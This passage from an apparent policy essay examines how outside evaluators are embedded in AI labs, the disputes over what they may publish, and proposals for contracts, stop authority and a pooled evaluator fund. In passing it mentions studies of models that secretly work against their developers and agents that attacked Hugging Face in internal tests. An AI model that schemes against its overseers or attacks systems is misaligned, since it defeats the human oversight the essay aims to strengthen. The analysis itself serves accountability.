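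SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing what Anthropic's August risk report says about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review. A trial period is reasonable with a new partner, but SecureBio's promotion to a higher tier depends on the company it is reviewing.

Anthropic's criteria for independence exclude, for example, evaluators who hold its shares or receive its funding, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. Donor-funded non-profits can meet this condition. Faculty is in a different position because Anthropic pays Accenture directly and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The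 AI Evaluator Forum's letter on embedding, which more than 200 researchers signed, also says that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company, so Accenture appears to fail both tests.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors. Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings, will help OpenAI debug its training, mainly to benefit OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

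*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, from the newsletter thezvi, welcomes these projects but argues that they are not what Altman promised. The evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal messages and can talk only to certain staff, and none will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves individual team members. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but much of the article's criticism relies on what OpenAI and the evaluators announced. For instance, OpenAI conceded in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

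The critics are right that the four projects don't fulfill Altman's pledge, because short projects with agreed limits are not employee-level access. The projects could still uncover serious problems. OpenAI presents them as part of its commitments under the Accord, which are much less demanding than the pledge.

### The dispute over publication

Two anonymous sources told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over evaluators' reports. By 8 October, Anthropic's position had apparently softened in some of the talks. Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all its discussions and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports and said it normally redacted confidential information.

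Companies have good reason to keep some information secret, since a rival could profit from a detailed account of how they train a model. But a description of a monitoring system may be both a trade secret and the main evidence that the system doesn't work. Under one contract that Reuters saw, an evaluator may not publish confidential information without the company's consent. If the company also decides what is confidential, it can block almost anything the evaluator wants to publish.

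Apollo's terms limit this risk. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

The rule on interviews is stricter. If an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that a safeguard failed, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so. The rule protects OpenAI from a mistaken employee, but it also lets OpenAI hold back true statements that are hard to prove any other way. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in internal tests.

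Employees may also be afraid to talk to evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive company information. According to CNBC, two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputes this. Either way, their former colleagues will probably be more careful when evaluators interview them.

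METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, while the companies have discussed having employees observe embedded teams. An observer is a sensible precaution when an evaluator is handling secret code, but would discourage staff from speaking candidly in an interview about a failed safeguard.

### A better contract

Charnock and colleagues recommend giving evaluators the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments. Evaluators could also ask for anything else, and the developer would need a specific reason to refuse. Evaluators would ideally stay inside the company continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer could check the facts and redact narrowly defined sensitive information, but the evaluator would control the text and tell readers whether any redaction affected the conclusions.

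Charnock and colleagues also mention exit clauses, which would let a developer withdraw before the findings come out. These clauses would undo much of the protection that the other terms provide, because a company would be most tempted to withdraw when the findings were bad. If companies insist on one, the contract should at least allow the evaluator to announce the withdrawal.

Evaluators also need rules on their next jobs. Certain senior bank examiners in the United States must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues suggest a waiting period before an evaluator joins one of the developer's competitors, mainly to protect trade secrets. A wait before joining the developer itself matters more for independence, as the METR evaluator's job talks with Anthropic suggest.

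Evaluators who work inside a developer for a long time may come to see things as the developer does. Charnock et al. propose that the evaluators' colleagues outside the developer periodically review their findings. The evaluating organization could go further by rotating its embedded staff, perhaps replacing a third of the team each year so that some of them always know the systems.

An evaluator's records can also become evidence in court. A federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators warn the developer of any such demand, where the law allows, and ask for confidential treatment. Developers have reason to care because, according to ITPro, California sued OpenAI in November over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control".

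These terms mostly protect the developer. To protect the evaluator, a contract could fix the length of the engagement and bar the developer from suing over a report written in good faith.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge several drawbacks to embedding evaluators in AI companies. Engineers and lawyers must spend time supporting the evaluators, and attacks on live systems may trigger false alarms or disrupt work. Evaluators may overhear secrets unrelated to their task, and employees may move sensitive discussions elsewhere. Since few organisations can do this work, embedding may take people away from testing models before release. Voluntary embedding also exposes cooperative companies to embarrassment and lawsuits that others avoid by refusing. Contracts cannot fix this last problem because they bind only those who sign them.

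### Who could make a company stop?

Even METR's agreement with Anthropic only lets METR investigate and publish. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Say No?* that this is not control. They define control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision, and prevent or interrupt an action in time to change the outcome. These people must also answer for failing to act.

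Rosenbacke and colleagues propose three steps, but for now they ask only for the first, which a company could take by itself. The company would record who made each important decision, who challenged it beforehand and whether anyone could still reverse it. An outside supervisor would read the whole record, and the public would get a summary. The company would also publish how long it takes to build its systems and how long to check them. The second step is a contract that gives an outsider the authority to stop the company, and the third is a law that makes the arrangement permanent.

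The evidence for this gradual approach includes a study of fifty older mechanisms, such as sports referees and second signatures. Almost all of them began as a single rule that one party adopted. The sample seems to consist mostly of mechanisms that lasted, so it doesn't show how often a voluntary first step fails to develop into a lasting mechanism.

Charnock and colleagues propose raising concerns within the company first. A named senior employee would be responsible for the response, and serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or a similar body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. As the system matures, a government agency would receive particularly serious concerns that nobody had addressed. Each step needs a deadline, or the recipient could delay acting. A contract might give the senior employee three days and the board another seven, after which the concern would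 automatically go to the outside supervisor.

The contract would also have to list what the supervisor can stop. It might let the supervisor halt a training run for a week or cut an agent's internet access, but not dismiss a manager or cancel a product. Stock exchanges similarly suspend trading after prices move by an amount fixed in advance. The trigger and the response are easier to agree on before anyone knows who will lose money.

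Kalkar and colleagues would not give evaluators the power to halt a training run. They think a regulator or court should treat an evaluator's findings as evidence, not as a verdict. This seems wise, because a small non-profit with that power would face enormous pressure before every report, and companies would show it as little as possible. The evaluator could report a danger while a separate supervisor decides whether to stop the work. Rosenbacke and colleagues also describe a supervisor, so the two proposals are compatible. But a supervisor whose authority comes only from a contract would still be vulnerable when the contract came up for renewal.

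### A pooled fund

Kalkar and colleagues propose that AI developers no longer choose their evaluators or pay them directly. They compare the present market with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that disliked one agency's rating could try another. Under their plan, a law would make AI companies pay into a pooled fund in advance, with fees that vary by how much evaluation each company needs and how difficult it is. A publicly accountable body would approve the budget and the fees, and the fund would publish an independent audit every year.

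A fund administrator, which neither companies nor evaluators would help to govern, would divide the money among five accounts:

- **Assessments:** the ordinary work of evaluating AI systems.
- **A protected reserve:** retests, repeat studies and responses to incidents. Neither the companies nor the original evaluators could block this spending.
- **Methods and new entrants:** training, shared testing methods and grants.
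- **Public reporting:** findings combined from many assessments.
- **Administration:** assigning work, security, audits and appeals.

Evaluators would compete for work by submitting plans describing their methods and the evidence they needed. A committee whose members served fixed terms would exclude inadequate plans, then compare the costs of the rest. If several evaluators qualified, it could rotate the work among them. A company could object to an evaluator only by documenting a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications.

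The administrator would pay evaluators when they reached agreed milestones, such as finishing data collection or submitting the final assessment. The amount would not depend on the result or on how many faults they found. The administrator would not see the findings, to keep it impartial.

A company that refused to provide information would have to offer an alternative, and the plan's arbitration authority would decide whether it was good enough. Disputes about the findings would go to a panel of other evaluators, paid from the protected reserve. Several of the plan's authors work for organisations involved in AI evaluation, which might one day receive money from such a fund. That is a reason to examine the fees closely, but it does not weaken the case for separating payment from selection.

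In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a federal body that would accredit auditors, collect fees and assign auditors to companies. They think recent Supreme Court decisions, including *Trump v. Slaughter*, have made independent agencies less able to provide neutral technical oversight themselves. They want Congress to make sure the government can still oversee private auditors.

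Unlike Kalkar and colleagues' fund, the clearinghouse would charge voluntary fees. Congress might find that easier to accept, and Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has endorsed the general idea of pooling money. But a company could avoid the system by not joining.

Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post, shows how much independence voluntary funding can provide. Meta put $130 million into a trust to support the board for six years and cannot take it back. The board's funding is therefore secure for a while, but the board still needs Meta to add more.

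### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An evaluator has 24 staff and spends $12 million a year, or $500,000 per employee, including computing. Three developers provide all its income. The table shows how much each developer can withdraw if it pays the evaluator directly, if it pays into a voluntary fund without a reserve, and if the law requires it to pay into the fund.

| Developer | Direct payment | Voluntary fund | Compulsory fund |
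|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6 million (50%) | $6 million (50%) | Nothing |
| B | $4 million (33%) | $4 million (33%) | Nothing |
| C | $2 million (17%) | $2 million (17%) | Nothing |

If developer A pays the evaluator directly, it can threaten 12 of the evaluator's 24 jobs by declining to renew its contract. If A instead pays into a voluntary fund that supports only this evaluator, it can do the same damage by leaving the fund. If the fund divides its money among several evaluators, A can't punish one of them without cutting the money available to all. A reserve of $6 million would replace A's payments for a year.

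If the fund is compulsory, A owes its $6 million whatever the evaluator finds. A can lobby the legislature for lower fees, but that takes much longer than cancelling a contract and affects every evaluator.

Now suppose that A takes back the evaluator's laptops and access passes. Under all three arrangements, the evaluator can no longer examine A's internal systems, because A keeps its models and records on its own computers and controls access to them. A compulsory fund changes only who pays the evaluator. It would keep paying for all 24 staff, but those assigned to A would have nothing to examine.

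Poorly designed payment rules could give A back some control over the money. If half of A's $6 million depended on completing data collection, A could hold up $3 million by withholding its logs. The fund should therefore count a documented refusal to provide the logs as completing that milestone.

### Objections to pooling

A fund that reassigned evaluators every year would lose much of the benefit of embedding them. Charnock and colleagues favour continuous assessment partly because evaluators gradually learn how a developer's systems work and can check whether old faults have returned. The fund could instead appoint each evaluator for three years and have it overlap with its successor for a few months, while still giving the developer no say in who is chosen.

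A more serious objection is that the fund would give its administrator a great deal of power. At present, an evaluator that loses one client can look for another. If a single administrator assigned all the work, an evaluator that offended it might find no other work, and companies and politicians would have only one organisation to influence. Fixed terms, published rules and outside audits would help. So would keeping the findings from the administrator, which would make it harder to reward lenient evaluators.

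These protections would be weaker if the fund belonged to the federal government. Officials the President can dismiss might run it, and the White House could withhold its money, as it did with the inspectors general's council. Kalkar and colleagues take as their model the board that oversees American company auditors, a non-profit that collects fees required by law and is supervised by a federal agency. A similar body for AI could hold its own money, though the agency would still approve its budget.

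Companies fear that evaluators will carry secrets from one developer to another. According to Reuters, one measure under discussion would bar an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Company laptops and checks on what leaves the building would reduce the risk further. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator with a strict waiting period may pose less risk than an ordinary employee, who may be free to join a competitor immediately.

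But waiting periods could shrink the already small pool of qualified evaluators. Someone who faces a year without suitable work may never become an evaluator unless the fund pays a salary during the wait. The fund's training grants should eventually produce more evaluators, but not soon enough for next year's models. A small fund should probably begin with the few developers whose models pose the greatest risks and expand as more evaluators qualify.

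Compulsory assessment may also reduce cooperation. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy the law. An embedded evaluator depends on engineers being willing to explain things, which a law cannot compel. A law could, however, require fees and a basic level of access while leaving developers free to offer more. Anthropic could still give METR a desk and a laptop, but it could no longer withdraw the fees or basic access in response to a bad report.
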